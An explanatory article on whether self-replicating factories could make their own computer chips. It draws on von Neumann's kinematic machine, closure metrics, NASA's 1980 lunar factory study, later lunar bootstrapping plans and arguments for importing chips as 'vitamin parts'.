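# Could self-replicating factories reproduce semiconductor fabrication?

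## Self-replicating machines, closure, and how chips are made

A kinematic self-replicating machine is a physical machine, or a set of machines, that builds a working copy of itself from parts or raw materials. "Kinematic" distinguishes it from programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Engineers have studied such machines since the late 1940s, mostly for places like the Moon, where freight is expensive and workers are few. The plan is usually to deliver a small first set of machines, called the seed, which builds a second set. The two sets then become four, and output keeps doubling. The idea could also apply on Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, remarked that a fully automated national industry would for practical purposes already be a self-replicating system.

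A self-replicating factory needs computers to direct its machines, so to copy itself completely it must also make computer chips. These are small pieces of silicon that carry up to many billions of electrical switches, called transistors. Some engineers expect that such a factory could make its own chips. Others would keep shipping them in from outside, and a smaller group would replace them with cruder computing devices that a simple workshop can produce. Much of the disagreement is about how many other things a factory must contain before it can make a chip, and the vocabulary for that debate grew out of a thought experiment.

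### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a machine must be organised to reproduce itself, and in lectures in 1948 and 1949 he sketched an organisation that would work. Burks (1969), who had edited and completed von Neumann's unfinished book on the subject, explains it clearly in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*.

One thought experiment imagines a lake with an endless supply of parts, of only a few kinds, floating on its surface. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists eight kinds in one version. Four handle signals: one passes a signal on if either of its inputs is active, one only if both are, one if the first is active and the second is not, and one produces its own signals. The other four are mechanical: a rigid girder, a part that welds, a part that cuts, and a "muscle" that contracts when it receives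 a signal.

A constructor, a machine built from these same eight kinds of part, floats on the lake. It carries a tape made of a zigzag chain of girders. An extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0. The 1s and 0s describe which parts the constructor has and how they connect.

The constructor reads the first entry on the tape, catches whatever part drifts by, and tests it. A signal part transmits a pulse, a muscle contracts, and a girder does neither. If the part is the wrong one, the constructor releases it and tries another. Once it has the right part, it finds the next in the same way, welds the two together, and continues down the list. At the end of the description, a second constructor floats beside the first, complete except that its tape is blank. The first constructor then copies its own tape onto the blank one, joint by joint, and its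 last instruction is to start the new machine.

Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, first as commands to carry out and then as marks to duplicate. The tape describes only the constructor, because the machine copies the tape in a separate step. Using the tape in this order answers an old objection, that a machine containing a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end.

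Von Neumann wanted a self-replicating machine to have four properties. The first is logical universality, the ability to carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. The second is construction capability, the ability to handle information, energy and materials of the same sort as those in its own body. The third is constructional universality, a stronger property than the second, which means the machine can build any finite machine that the given kinds of part allow, as long as the supply of each kind never runs out. The fourth, self-reproduction, then requires little more. The constructor is itself a finite machine made from those parts, so it can build a copy of itself if given its own description.

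His proof that a machine could have all four properties used a later, more abstract model, an endless grid of square cells that each take one of 29 states. The kinematic version stayed informal. Nobody built it or fully designed it, and Freitas and Merkle report one estimate that it might have needed hundreds of thousands or millions of parts.

For the question of chips, the model's weak point is the lake, because the constructor only finds parts there and joins them, and never makes one. Von Neumann pointed out that anyone can make the problem of self-replication disappear by choosing complicated enough parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. Von Neumann chose far simpler parts, but four of his eight kinds are logic elements, which are what a chip provides, and the lake supplies them ready-made.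 Burks was explicit that the model deals with control and logic and is unsuited to the chemistry or physics of reproduction, so the proof leaves open whether any machine can make the parts as well as assemble them.

Newer designs mostly share this starting point. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of small machines, most about 120 blocks in size, that together can read instructions, copy them and build. The machines need only five types of block, all supplied from outside. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) discusses a "degree of self-replication" that expresses how complex a replicating system is, which partly guards against the trick with the fuse. It still treats computers and lasers as light components to send to a space factory rather than make there.

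### Closure

Take the lake away and the factory has to supply itself. Closure is the degree to which it can do so, and full closure means that nothing comes from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three requirements. A system has matter closure if it can work materials in every way that its own construction demands. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to drive that construction, and information closure if it can direct all the processes involved. A lunar factory that makes every bolt of its copy but takes orders from operators on Earth has only partial information closure. (The term does not imply a sealed box. Ore and sunlight still come in, and the factory simply has to gather them itself.)

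Chips make up very little of a factory's matter, but its control system runs on them. A factory that cannot make chips therefore cannot switch on the copy it builds, even though its gap in matter closure is small.

Full closure already exists in one sense. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, since otherwise there would be none. Critics have replied that this system includes people, who do much of the work and whom no factory produces. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system counts as self-replicating if it produces all of its own physical structure, whoever controls it. That is a fair answer about physical structure, but a factory without workers would still need a substitute for everything those people know and do.

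Closure also depends on the product. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in iron ore, limestone and coal, made its own steel, glass and engines, and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in car manufacturing. To replicate itself, though, River Rouge would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a closed factory manufactures every component of itself and all the tools that manufacture those components.

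By that standard, owning a fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon or another semiconductor) is a first step. Chen (2026), in *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*, reported in July that the carmaker Tesla, which is also developing humanoid robots, had ordered equipment for its own chip development facility in Austin, Texas. A robot maker that produces its own chips makes one more of its robots' parts itself, but it still gets the chipmaking machines from other companies.

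A self-replicating factory also needs more than a process for making each part. The NASA study set three tests, which designers must apply to every part and every material. The factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. If each copy of the factory needs ten thousand chips and is due within a year, a workshop that makes one working chip a week can make the right kind of part but is too slow.

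### When the parts list ends

To close the gaps between what a factory contains and what it can make, designers add a machine for each missing item, then find that the new machines contain parts the factory can't make. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where fixing the number of e's changes the number of t's.

Whether the process ever stops depends on how many new kinds of part each round brings in. Let r be the average number of new kinds that the factory must add in order to make one kind already on its list. "New" is the important word: if a lathe uses a bearing that is already on the list, the bearing adds nothing. Suppose the list starts with 1,000 kinds. Making them brings in 1,000r more, making those brings in 1,000r², and the full list is

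1,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …).

If r is 1 or more, this sum grows without limit and no finite factory can reach closure. If r is below 1, the sum converges to 1,000/(1 − r), which is 2,000 kinds at r = 0.5, 10,000 at r = 0.9, and 100,000 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.9, for example, the first round adds 900 kinds, the second 810, and the third 729.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the criterion that r must stay below 1, but they don't estimate r for any real industry. This is a serious gap because raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the factory's catalogue ten times longer, and that difference in r would be hard to detect in a design study. They add that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

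Treating r as constant is also a simplification. As the list grows, the next part is more likely to be on it already, so r should fall as the design proceeds. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro made a related argument in 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath reproduce. They reasoned that taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of parts, many of them identical. A finite number of operations makes those parts, and a still smaller number of machines performs the operations, so the list must end. But this guarantees only that the list ends somewhere short of the whole of existing industry, and a seed within that limit could still be too large to deliver by rocket or even by ship.

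Some parts add more to the average than others. A steel bracket needs a saw and a drill, which the factory has anyway. A chip needs ultrapure gases, vacuum chambers, and extremely accurate lenses or mirrors, which hardly anything else in the factory needs. Most of the list might close within a few rounds while the chip branch kept growing.

### Three ways to count closure

People often give closure as a percentage, and the answer depends heavily on what they count.

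The oldest measure of closure, the "Tukey ratio", is based on mass. It divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system takes in to replicate itself, so a fully closed factory has a ratio of zero. Several studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable, or a Tukey ratio between 0.04 and 0.10. The remainder was microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Engineers call these vitamin parts. The studies looked at plants that make particular products rather than copies of themselves, so the percentages apply only loosely to self-replicating factories.

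Freitas and Zachary worked out a more exact version for the lunar factory of the NASA study, element by element. For each chemical element they asked how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to get the amount that one kilogram of finished product requires. The answer is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the extraction process recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Silicon makes up 20.4 per cent of the soil in their data, so a product that is one-tenth silicon needs only about half a kilogram of soil per kilogram for its silicon. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million. A product that is just 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of product.

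Because of rare elements like these, a factory must process far more soil to reach full closure than to reach 90 per cent. In all three material mixes that Freitas and Zachary tried, processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gave more than 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. They concluded that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 or 10 per cent.

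Chips barely affect closure when it is measured by mass. If a 100-tonne factory imports only its 10 kilograms of chips, its closure is still 99.99 per cent. Measuring closure by element can even make chips look easy to produce, since they are mostly silicon, which is abundant. Neither measure accounts for the difficulty of turning silicon into a chip.

Counting by kind of part gives a different result. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets one condition for the total output of a growing space industry and separate conditions for each class of goods, so a surplus of steel cannot make up for missing electronics or actuators (the motors and similar devices that move a machine). This is surely the right method, because a factory with twice the steel it needs but no control boards produces nothing. Electronics are also part of nearly every system. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*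 (2020) holds that a spacecraft could in theory replicate all of its systems, but lists computers, chips, sensors and radios among the components to bring from Earth rather than build on board. The general circuitry inside actuators is also on that list, and it appears under mining, propulsion and replication.

The third way is to count cost, or the equipment needed to make a product. Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, thought designers should pay more attention to how much the machinery weighs relative to its product. He said microelectronics tops everyone's list of vitamin parts because chipmaking uses many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1, but that is just the number of ounces in a metric ton rather than a measurement from an actual fab. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*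 (2016) likewise concludes that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure, because chipmaking equipment is heavy, costly to launch, and would absorb much of the young industry's effort while it was trying to copy itself.

So a report of "96 per cent closure" may be perfectly accurate and still leave out most of the work.

### How a chip is made

Chipmaking starts with quartz. Furnaces heat it with carbon to produce silicon about 98 or 99 per cent pure, which is pure enough for alloying with aluminium but not for electronics. Chemical plants convert this silicon into a liquid compound, distil the liquid, and turn it back into solid silicon with roughly one foreign atom per billion or fewer. Crystal growers melt the purified silicon, touch a small crystal to the surface and pull it slowly upwards, so that the melt freezes onto it as one large crystal. Saws cut the resulting cylinder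 into wafers less than a millimetre thick, most often 300 millimetres across in modern fabs, and polishing machines make them extremely flat.

The fab then builds many chips side by side on the wafer, forming their circuits in layers by repeating a short cycle of steps. In the first step, deposition, a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or some other material, often only a few atoms to a few hundred atoms thick. The next step, lithography, prints the pattern. A machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A scanner then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, shrinking it from a larger version on a plate called a mask. A developer liquid washes away the resist where the light fell (or, with some resists, where it did not). The most advanced fabs print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5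 nanometres. An electron beam can also draw a pattern directly, without a mask, but far more slowly.

Next, a reactive gas or liquid etches away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, and another machine strips off the remaining resist, leaving the pattern in the film itself. At some layers the fab also dopes the silicon by firing atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into chosen areas. A tiny concentration of these atoms changes how the silicon conducts, and the contrast between differently doped regions allows a transistor to switch a current on and off. The early cycles form the transistors, and the later ones add the metal wiring that connects them, which fills a dozen or more levels on an advanced chip.

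Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it, to within a few nanometres on the finest chips. A leading-edge chip, one from the most advanced process in volume production, goes through about a thousand steps over roughly three months, and the errors compound. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 per cent of the chips unharmed, only 37 per cent would survive them all. At 99.99 per cent per step, about 90 per cent would. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and much of the skill in running a fab goes into raising it.

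Dust reduces the share of chips that work. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes an $11 billion fab that the American chipmaker Texas Instruments is building in Lehi, Utah. One speck can ruin a chip there, and people remain a serious source of contamination even in full protective clothing, so robots already do many of the jobs inside. Because chips are so sensitive to contamination, the fab's air and water systems are part of the production process, and a factory built to copy a fab would have to copy them too.

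When the last layer is finished, a machine touches fine needles to the contacts of each chip and runs test signals through it. Saws then cut the wafer into separate chips. Packaging machines mount each good chip on a base whose larger contacts fit a circuit board, connect the chip to the base, and seal it against damp and damage. The manufacturer then tests the chip again.

Almost every machine in this sequence has chips in its sensors, motors and controllers, so a modern fab needs chips to make chips. This does not make self-replication logically impossible, because engineers made the first integrated circuits around 1960 with equipment that contained none, and the industry advanced from there. A seed could carry its first chips with it instead of repeating that history, provided the factory could make replacements before the originals wore out.

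## The view that a robotic industry could make its own chips

The best reason to expect a robotic industry to make its own chips is that human-staffed industry already does. Friedman's argument about American factories also applies to chipmaking if it is extended to the whole world, because every scanner, vacuum pump and crystal furnace in a fab came from another factory. The world therefore already has a complete set of machines for making chips, including the machines that make the chipmaking machines. Freitas and Zachary make this point in terms of sets, describing the machines that make all other machines as a subset of all machines.

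People now run this set of machines. They install and repair equipment, notice when something is going wrong, and decide what to build next. If robots could do all of that work, the same machines could keep reproducing themselves without people, and they would make chips as part of that process.

The argument proceeds one job at a time. Today's economy has closure if its workers count as part of it. If a robot takes over one worker's job, the economy must also build and maintain that robot, but it already builds robots, so it still has closure. The same reasoning applies to each remaining job until robots do all the work. No step requires inventing a smaller fab or a new way of making chips.

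Freitas and Gilbreath described much the same path in 1982. They called an industrialised nation a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. Machines first took over the heavy work, and computers would later take over the planning, replacing top managers last. They didn't expect this soon, because they thought some jobs would resist automation and people would keep doing them for a long time for economic reasons.

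The argument has a minor gap, because an economy can own machines that nobody still knows how to make, either because the company that built them has closed or because the people who understood them have retired. That may well be true of some old equipment, but it is hardly a worry for chips, since toolmakers deliver new chipmaking machines every year. Size is a bigger problem. The argument shows that a closed set of machines exists, but the only known example is the whole world's industry. Anyone who wants a factory small enough to ship has to show that a much smaller set would also work. NASA's 1980 summer study is the classic attempt.

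### A 100-tonne factory for the Moon

In 1979 Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, said in a speech in San Francisco that the technology for a self-replicating machine already existed and that developing one might take about a decade. According to Freitas and Merkle, the leaders of the 1980 study still planned to avoid the subject because it was controversial. Frosch joined the group in its third week and insisted that it look into fully self-replicating systems. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then left their team and formed a new one to study them. The whole summer study, including their part, lasted ten weeks and took about 10,000 hours of work.

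*Feasibility*, a section of the study's report, compares the team's two designs. In von Tiesenhausen's, a complete factory builds complete copies of itself, three in the simplest plan, and then switches to making useful products. Freitas's design, the one with detailed estimates, is a single factory that grows outward from a 100-tonne seed.

After the seed lands on the Moon, its robots put up a temporary solar array. They set out radio beacons for navigation and level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of flat basalt slabs. Other robots build the factory on this floor, under a roof of solar cells. Setting up takes a year. The finished factory is a disc 120 metres across and should make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of the seed.

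Freitas and Gilbreath give these masses for its parts:

| Part of the seed | What it does | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Lay the floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing sector | Separates soil into elements and compounds | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication sector | Turns these materials into parts | 0.1–20.4 |
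| Assembly sector, with warehouse and transport | Stores parts and fits them together | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | Install and mend machines | 4 |
| Central computer | Coordinates everything | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | Supplies power | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The 100 tonnes and the one year were both starting assumptions. A hundred tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell between the 433 tonnes of an earlier design for an interstellar probe and the 15 to 107 tonnes that other engineers had estimated for partly self-replicating lunar factories. It was also close to the practical minimum, because some equipment can't be scaled down in proportion below a certain size. The smallest sensible acid plant for treating lunar soil weighed about a tonne, and the design already had two of 1.25 tonnes each. The team then added up its estimates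 and got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes, which it found consistent with 100 tonnes, though such a wide range made agreement easy.

### A million parts, mostly cast in plaster

The fabrication sector is the part of the design most relevant to chips. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study (LMF stands for "lunar manufacturing facility"), estimates that perhaps 300 basic fabrication techniques are in wide use on Earth and proposes that a seed could manage with four. Casting in plaster moulds would produce most of the parts, and a laser would cut, weld and polish the minority that needed a closer fit. Vapour deposition, which lets hot metal vapour settle on a surface as a thin film, would supply aluminium sheet for mirrors, solar cells, wire and microelectronics. Extrusion would draw molten basalt into thread for insulating the wires.

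Nobody had a parts list for the seed, so the team guessed the number of parts from their average weight. Parts average about a kilogram in a large aircraft and half a kilogram in a car. To be cautious, the team assumed 0.1 kilograms, which gives a 100-tonne seed a million parts. It also assumed about a thousand copies of each part, and therefore about a thousand kinds. A casting robot could keep one sample of every kind in a library weighing 100 kilograms and press a sample into wet plaster whenever it needed a mould. To cast a million parts in a year, the robot would have to fill a tray with moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, or about one part every 30 seconds.

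This argument is quite persuasive for brackets and pulleys. The appendix also has a good answer to the worry that a machine can't make parts as precise as its own. The laser's mirrors are its hardest part to make, since they need very accurate surfaces, but an engineer the team consulted pointed out that a laser can finish a rough mirror to the accuracy another laser requires. Toolmaking on Earth advanced in a similar way. Charles Rosen, a robotics researcher quoted by Freitas and Merkle, gave the example of early lathes, which made parts for better lathes, which made parts for even better ones. If each generation of machines can be more precise than the last, a crude workshop could in principle develop into a fab.

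But the calculation is based on a list of typical parts that includes bolts, nuts, screws, gaskets, pipes and hoses, and no electronic components. The thousand kinds of part can all be cast, cut or drawn.

### The electronics module

Electronics has a separate module, but the team said little about it. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives its mass as 7,000 kilograms and its power draw as perhaps 20 kilowatts, which are 7 per cent of the seed's nominal mass and about 1 per cent of its power. Both figures come from a 1980 personal communication from a person named Meylink. The appendix does not list the machines they cover or give the number of circuits those machines would make.

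The summary table in Freitas and Gilbreath does not quite agree with this. It lists electronics at 3,000 kilograms, in brackets, and the printed totals add up only without that entry. Including the full 7,000 kilograms would move the seed's range to between 70 and 153 tonnes, a small change given how wide the range is. It matters more that the estimate for the hardest part of the factory has the least support of any in the design.

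For the circuits themselves, the appendix refers to the study's chapter on orbital factories and to a May 1981 conference paper by William Zachary, Freitas's co-author on the lunar factory. According to its title, Zachary's paper is a feasibility study of making integrated circuits and other electronics in space from lunar material. In the orbital chapter, Freitas and Gilbreath class electronic components as a mid-term product, after simple structures made from the Space Shuttle's discarded fuel tanks and before robots and satellites. An orbital factory would therefore add electronics as it grew, whereas the lunar seed had to have it from the start.

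The Moon could supply the raw materials. Besides silicon, the lunar soil in the study's data contains 6.8 per cent aluminium, which chipmakers then used for wiring, 0.066 per cent phosphorus and about 5 parts per million boron. A chip needs only traces of phosphorus and boron for doping. The Moon's vacuum also suits vapour deposition, but the lunar workshop falls short on fine patterning. According to the appendix, lasers can scribe lines 5 to 10 micrometres wide on a wafer, roughly the width of the finest features on the first microprocessors of the early 1970s. Making a transistor takes much more than scribing lines, though, and none of the four basic techniques grows a silicon crystal or dopes it.

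The team estimated that the seed's computers would need about 16 billion bits of working memory. That would take about 240,000 of the 64-kilobit memory chips that were new in 1980, nearly a quarter of the assumed million parts, and the electronics module would have had to make them all within the year. Today 16 billion bits fit on a single ordinary memory chip. A modern version of the seed would therefore need far fewer chips, but making that one chip takes equipment far beyond what the team had in mind, such as an EUV scanner, which weighs more than the entire seed.

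### What the team left unproved

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* offers only a plausibility argument that the factory could make all of its own parts. A rigorous demonstration of parts closure would require listing every part, down to the last washer, and matching each one to a machine that could make it in time. The paper estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for the simplest system, several times as long as the whole summer study, and calls it "beyond the scope of the present study". It argues instead that machines in space will probably contain the same general kinds of part as machines on Earth, and that the four techniques can make those kinds. Its list of kinds omits chips, so the argument does not show that the factory could make them.

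*Feasibility* sets out a four-phase programme to settle the matter by building things. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, copies its program to the new arm and switches it on. The second arm must then build a third, in what the team called the Fertility Test, to prove that it has inherited the ability to replicate. In Phase B, the arm also assembles other products. Phase C supplies only bars, ingots and sheets instead of ready-made parts, and Phase D supplies only soil and ore.

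Chips would still have to be supplied for much of this programme. In the three-stage version that Freitas and Merkle describe, the robot first works with finished circuit cards and later with separate chips, bearings and gears. It builds the machines that make parts only in the last stage, and their examples are machines for making gears and printed circuit boards. A circuit board is the plate that chips are mounted on, and it is far easier to make than a chip.

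The appendix forecast that the automation for fabrication and assembly would be ready within 10 to 20 years, given enough money and people. Its most encouraging example was a new plant in Japan where Fujitsu Fanuc planned to have robots make robots under about 100 supervisors. According to the appendix, once such a plant could make all the machines and components in it, it could build a copy of itself. Those components include the minicomputers that controlled the robots, and their chips. By 2000, when the 20 years ended, no one had built a self-replicating factory. NASA never funded the programme, so this is little evidence about whether it would have worked, but it is a reason to be careful with similar later forecasts.

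### Working up to chips in generations

More than thirty years after the summer study, a group at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed a way around the electronics module. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, which first appeared in 2013, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) dropped the idea of a seed that can copy itself on arrival. Their first machines instead build a cruder second generation, using poor alloys and electronics from Earth. Each later generation is more capable, and electronics production gradually moves to the Moon. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with machinery of the 1700s and advancing to that of the 2000s in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

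| Generation | Electronics | Target share made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines come from Earth | – |
| 2 | Finished electronics boxes come from Earth | – |
| 2.5 | The Moon makes crude resistors and capacitors; boxes still come from Earth | – |
| 3 | The Moon makes circuit boards, housings and simple components; chips come from Earth | 90% |
| 4 | The Moon builds large equipment, including lithography machines | 95% |
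| 5 | The Moon makes chips | 99% |
| 6 | The Moon makes everything | 100% |

This approach has advantages over the 1980 design. The first lithography machines run on chips from Earth. Early lunar chips can have far fewer transistors than the best on Earth, provided they are good enough to run lunar machines. The proposal also does not require every copy of the factory to contain everything. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few regions on Earth supply everyone else, so chipmaking would not have to fit into a 100-tonne seed as it did in the 1980 design.

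Metzger and colleagues tested the plan with a spreadsheet model and reported two main cases. The slower one uses 12 tonnes of equipment landed from Earth over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, the machines build as quickly as they can, and the case ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and 100,000 robots. It requires 41 tonnes from Earth because a larger industry needs more imported electronics. Both cases assume two-year generations, enough sunlight to work 70 per cent of the time, and 3D printers that can each produce 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour at full speed. Metzger and colleagues call that printing rate a high estimate, since commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour.

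The model treats electronics mainly as mass. Each first-generation machine contains 15 to 30 kilograms of electronics, and the first set of machines contains about 390 kilograms out of a total of 7.7 tonnes, or 5 per cent. At the same proportion, 40,000 tonnes of industry would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics, roughly fifty times the total mass landed from Earth in that case. This is the paper's main reason for making chips on the Moon. When the model was run without lunar chipmaking, the mass that had to be launched from Earth grew exponentially.

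The model does not include a chip factory. It gives production rates for gases, plastics, metals and printed parts, but none for electronics, and no mass or output for a lithography machine. Each later generation is extrapolated from the first, with machines assumed to be heavier while materials are still poor. The percentages in the table above are targets that the authors entered as inputs. They say that if the industry missed these targets, it could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable.

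The figures for clean space are the closest thing to an estimate of the mass chipmaking would require. Generation 3 has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that generation 4 can build dust-free laboratories for the lithography machines and other electronics equipment. Reinforcing the walls takes another 10 tonnes of metal. In the slower case, the whole industry weighs about 100 tonnes for much of this period, so the construction equipment alone would be a huge burden, even before any lenses were made.

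The results therefore support the claim that a few dozen tonnes from Earth would be enough to start a lunar industry if it could make 99 per cent of its electronics by the fifth generation. They do not show whether the robots could do this.

### "As easily as human workers"

Metzger and colleagues are confident that, after another couple of decades of progress in dexterity, machine vision and autonomy, lunar robots will make lithography machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth".

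Almost by definition, a robot that matches human workers at every task will match them at making chips, given the same parts, instruments and instructions. But human workers on Earth find this difficult, even though they start with lenses, motors, light sources and sensors made in other specialised factories. On the Moon, robots would have to build those factories too. Dexterity helps with final assembly and many other tasks, but the paper's claim is about an entire branch of industry, which the model does not include.

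The paper's forecast for the robots is also more modest than the claim. It uses a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who ranked machine abilities by comparison with animals. He expected robots to match a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. The robots that build lithography machines in generation 4 are at the mouse level. They improve at a task through simple rewards and penalties, under close supervision, and people on Earth operate some of them by remote control. On Moravec's scale, only human-level robots can reason abstractly and cope with the unexpected, and unexpected problems are a large part of getting a precision instrument to work.

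The likely reply is that people on Earth would direct the robots. Radio signals take about 2.5 seconds to get to the Moon and back, and the authors think operators could handle this delay by working in a simulation that the robots then imitate. That seems reasonable for turning screws, but aligning a set of lenses this way would be much harder, since the simulation is only as good as its model of the lenses. The industry would also fall short of information closure for as long as it relied on this help.

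The robots can be considerably slower and clumsier than people without ruining the plan, provided they eventually finish the work. In the model, assembling each generation 4 machine takes an average of seven weeks of one robot's time. Tripling all the assembly times either raised the mass that had to be landed from Earth to about 83 tonnes or lengthened the programme by six to eight years. If the robots cannot do some step in building a lithography machine at all, the plan becomes the version without lunar chips, in which imports keep growing.

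### A whole industry that copies itself

Both lunar plans have to fit chipmaking into a small industry or grow it from one. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, avoids this step by starting from the existing economy on Earth. Its authors describe the note as rough. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras they wear and advising them as they work. Robots take over more of the physical jobs as they improve, and people keep those they still do better. Eventually robots do everything, including making more robots.

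Forethought expects an array of machines across many factories to replicate as a whole, with each machine making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot would copy itself. Many of the robots would be humanoid at first, because most equipment has controls, doors and walkways designed for people, so humanoid robots could take over existing plants without a redesign. Later, they could have whatever shape suits the work.

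This version of the job-by-job argument includes a plausible account of how the transition would happen, and it is the strongest form of the view. The robots would start with working fabs and the companies that equip them, so they would not have to reinvent lithography using mixed alloys and crude resistors. If they could not do some task in a chip plant, people could keep doing it, and the industry would still make its own chips with a few human workers. In *Feasibility*, the 1980 team similarly noted that people might live inside the lunar factory and help it reproduce.

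The order in which AI has developed also suits this version better than Moravec's scale did. Forethought expects AI to automate mental work before manual work, because there is far more data on how people do mental tasks and there are fewer practical obstacles to doing them on a computer. If so, the planning and fault-finding that the mouse-level robots lacked could arrive early, and robotic dexterity would come last.

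On this view, the self-replicating factory is no longer small or in one place, because it includes every supplier on which a fab depends, in whatever country. A robotic economy on that scale could very probably make its own chips, because it would be today's economy with robots doing the work. A company or country that automated only its own factories would have only the stages of chipmaking it already had, and would have to build the rest or keep buying from those who had them.

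## The view that chips would still come from outside

A self-replicating factory doesn't need full closure if it can buy chips. Several designers of self-replicating machines have settled for chips from outside, mainly because of cost. Chips are light and easy to ship, while the equipment that makes them is heavy and hard to copy. Some people doubt that a small or isolated industry could make chips at all, at least for a very long time.

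### Why import chips first

The term "vitamin part" comes from biology. Humans reproduce themselves, but they can't make vitamin C, as most other vertebrates do, so they have to eat it. Freitas and Merkle call this the classic example of self-replication without complete closure. A person needs very little vitamin C, so depending on outside supplies is usually no great burden, and the same is true of a factory that needs a few kilograms of chips.

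Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that if a lunar factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass, only the other 4 per cent has to come from Earth, so each tonne shipped produces 25 tonnes of factory. Making chips there too would save very little freight and require many tonnes of extra equipment. Friedman therefore thought chips were a poor choice for local production, "at least early in the evolution" of such an industry.

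His qualification matters because heavy equipment can be worth having if it is used enough. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes measuring how long a machine takes to make its own weight in product. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. Freitas and Merkle estimate 24 days for a chipmaking machine that finishes one chip a minute, but their arithmetic implies that each chip weighs an ounce or more. A bare chip one centimetre square weighs about 0.2 grams. Even a one-tonne machine making one of these a minute would take nearly ten years to produce its own weight.

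A young industry has no use for a tonne of chips. It would spend years building the equipment to make them and then leave it idle most of the time. A much larger industry could keep the same equipment fully occupied, so the cost argument weakens as the industry grows.

### The last few per cent

Rare elements are another reason to stop short of full closure. Freitas and Zachary's extraction ratio, R, is the number of kilograms of lunar soil needed per kilogram of product, and it is about 750 if the product is 1 per cent copper. A factory that processes 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gets 14/750 of the copper it needs, or about 2 per cent, and has to import the rest. Copper is only 1 per cent of the product, so the shortage lowers total closure by slightly less than one percentage point. Closure rises quickly at first and then hardly at all because the common elements make up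 most of the mass and each rare one adds very little.

Freitas and Zachary assume that the factory extracts every element it needs from the same soil. The element that is hardest to get in sufficient quantity then sets R for the whole factory. If each batch of soil yielded only one element, the factory would have to add up the ratios for all of them. They calculated R for three possible compositions:

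| Assumed composition of the factory | Elements | R at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as American industrial consumption, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 |
| "Demandite", the average mix of non-fuel resources Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| Direct estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

At 90 per cent closure, R is only 2 to 14, so a 100-tonne seed would have to process 200 to 1,400 tonnes of soil per copy. Full closure would require 4,500 tonnes with the 18-element design and almost 300,000 tonnes with the 84-element design.

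These results measure something different from the similar figures of 90 to 96 per cent closure in earlier studies of space manufacturing. The earlier studies left out parts that were hard to make, such as chips and bearings. Freitas and Zachary's calculation leaves out elements that are hard to find, so its imports would arrive as ingots or powder. A factory could easily need to import both the parts and the elements.

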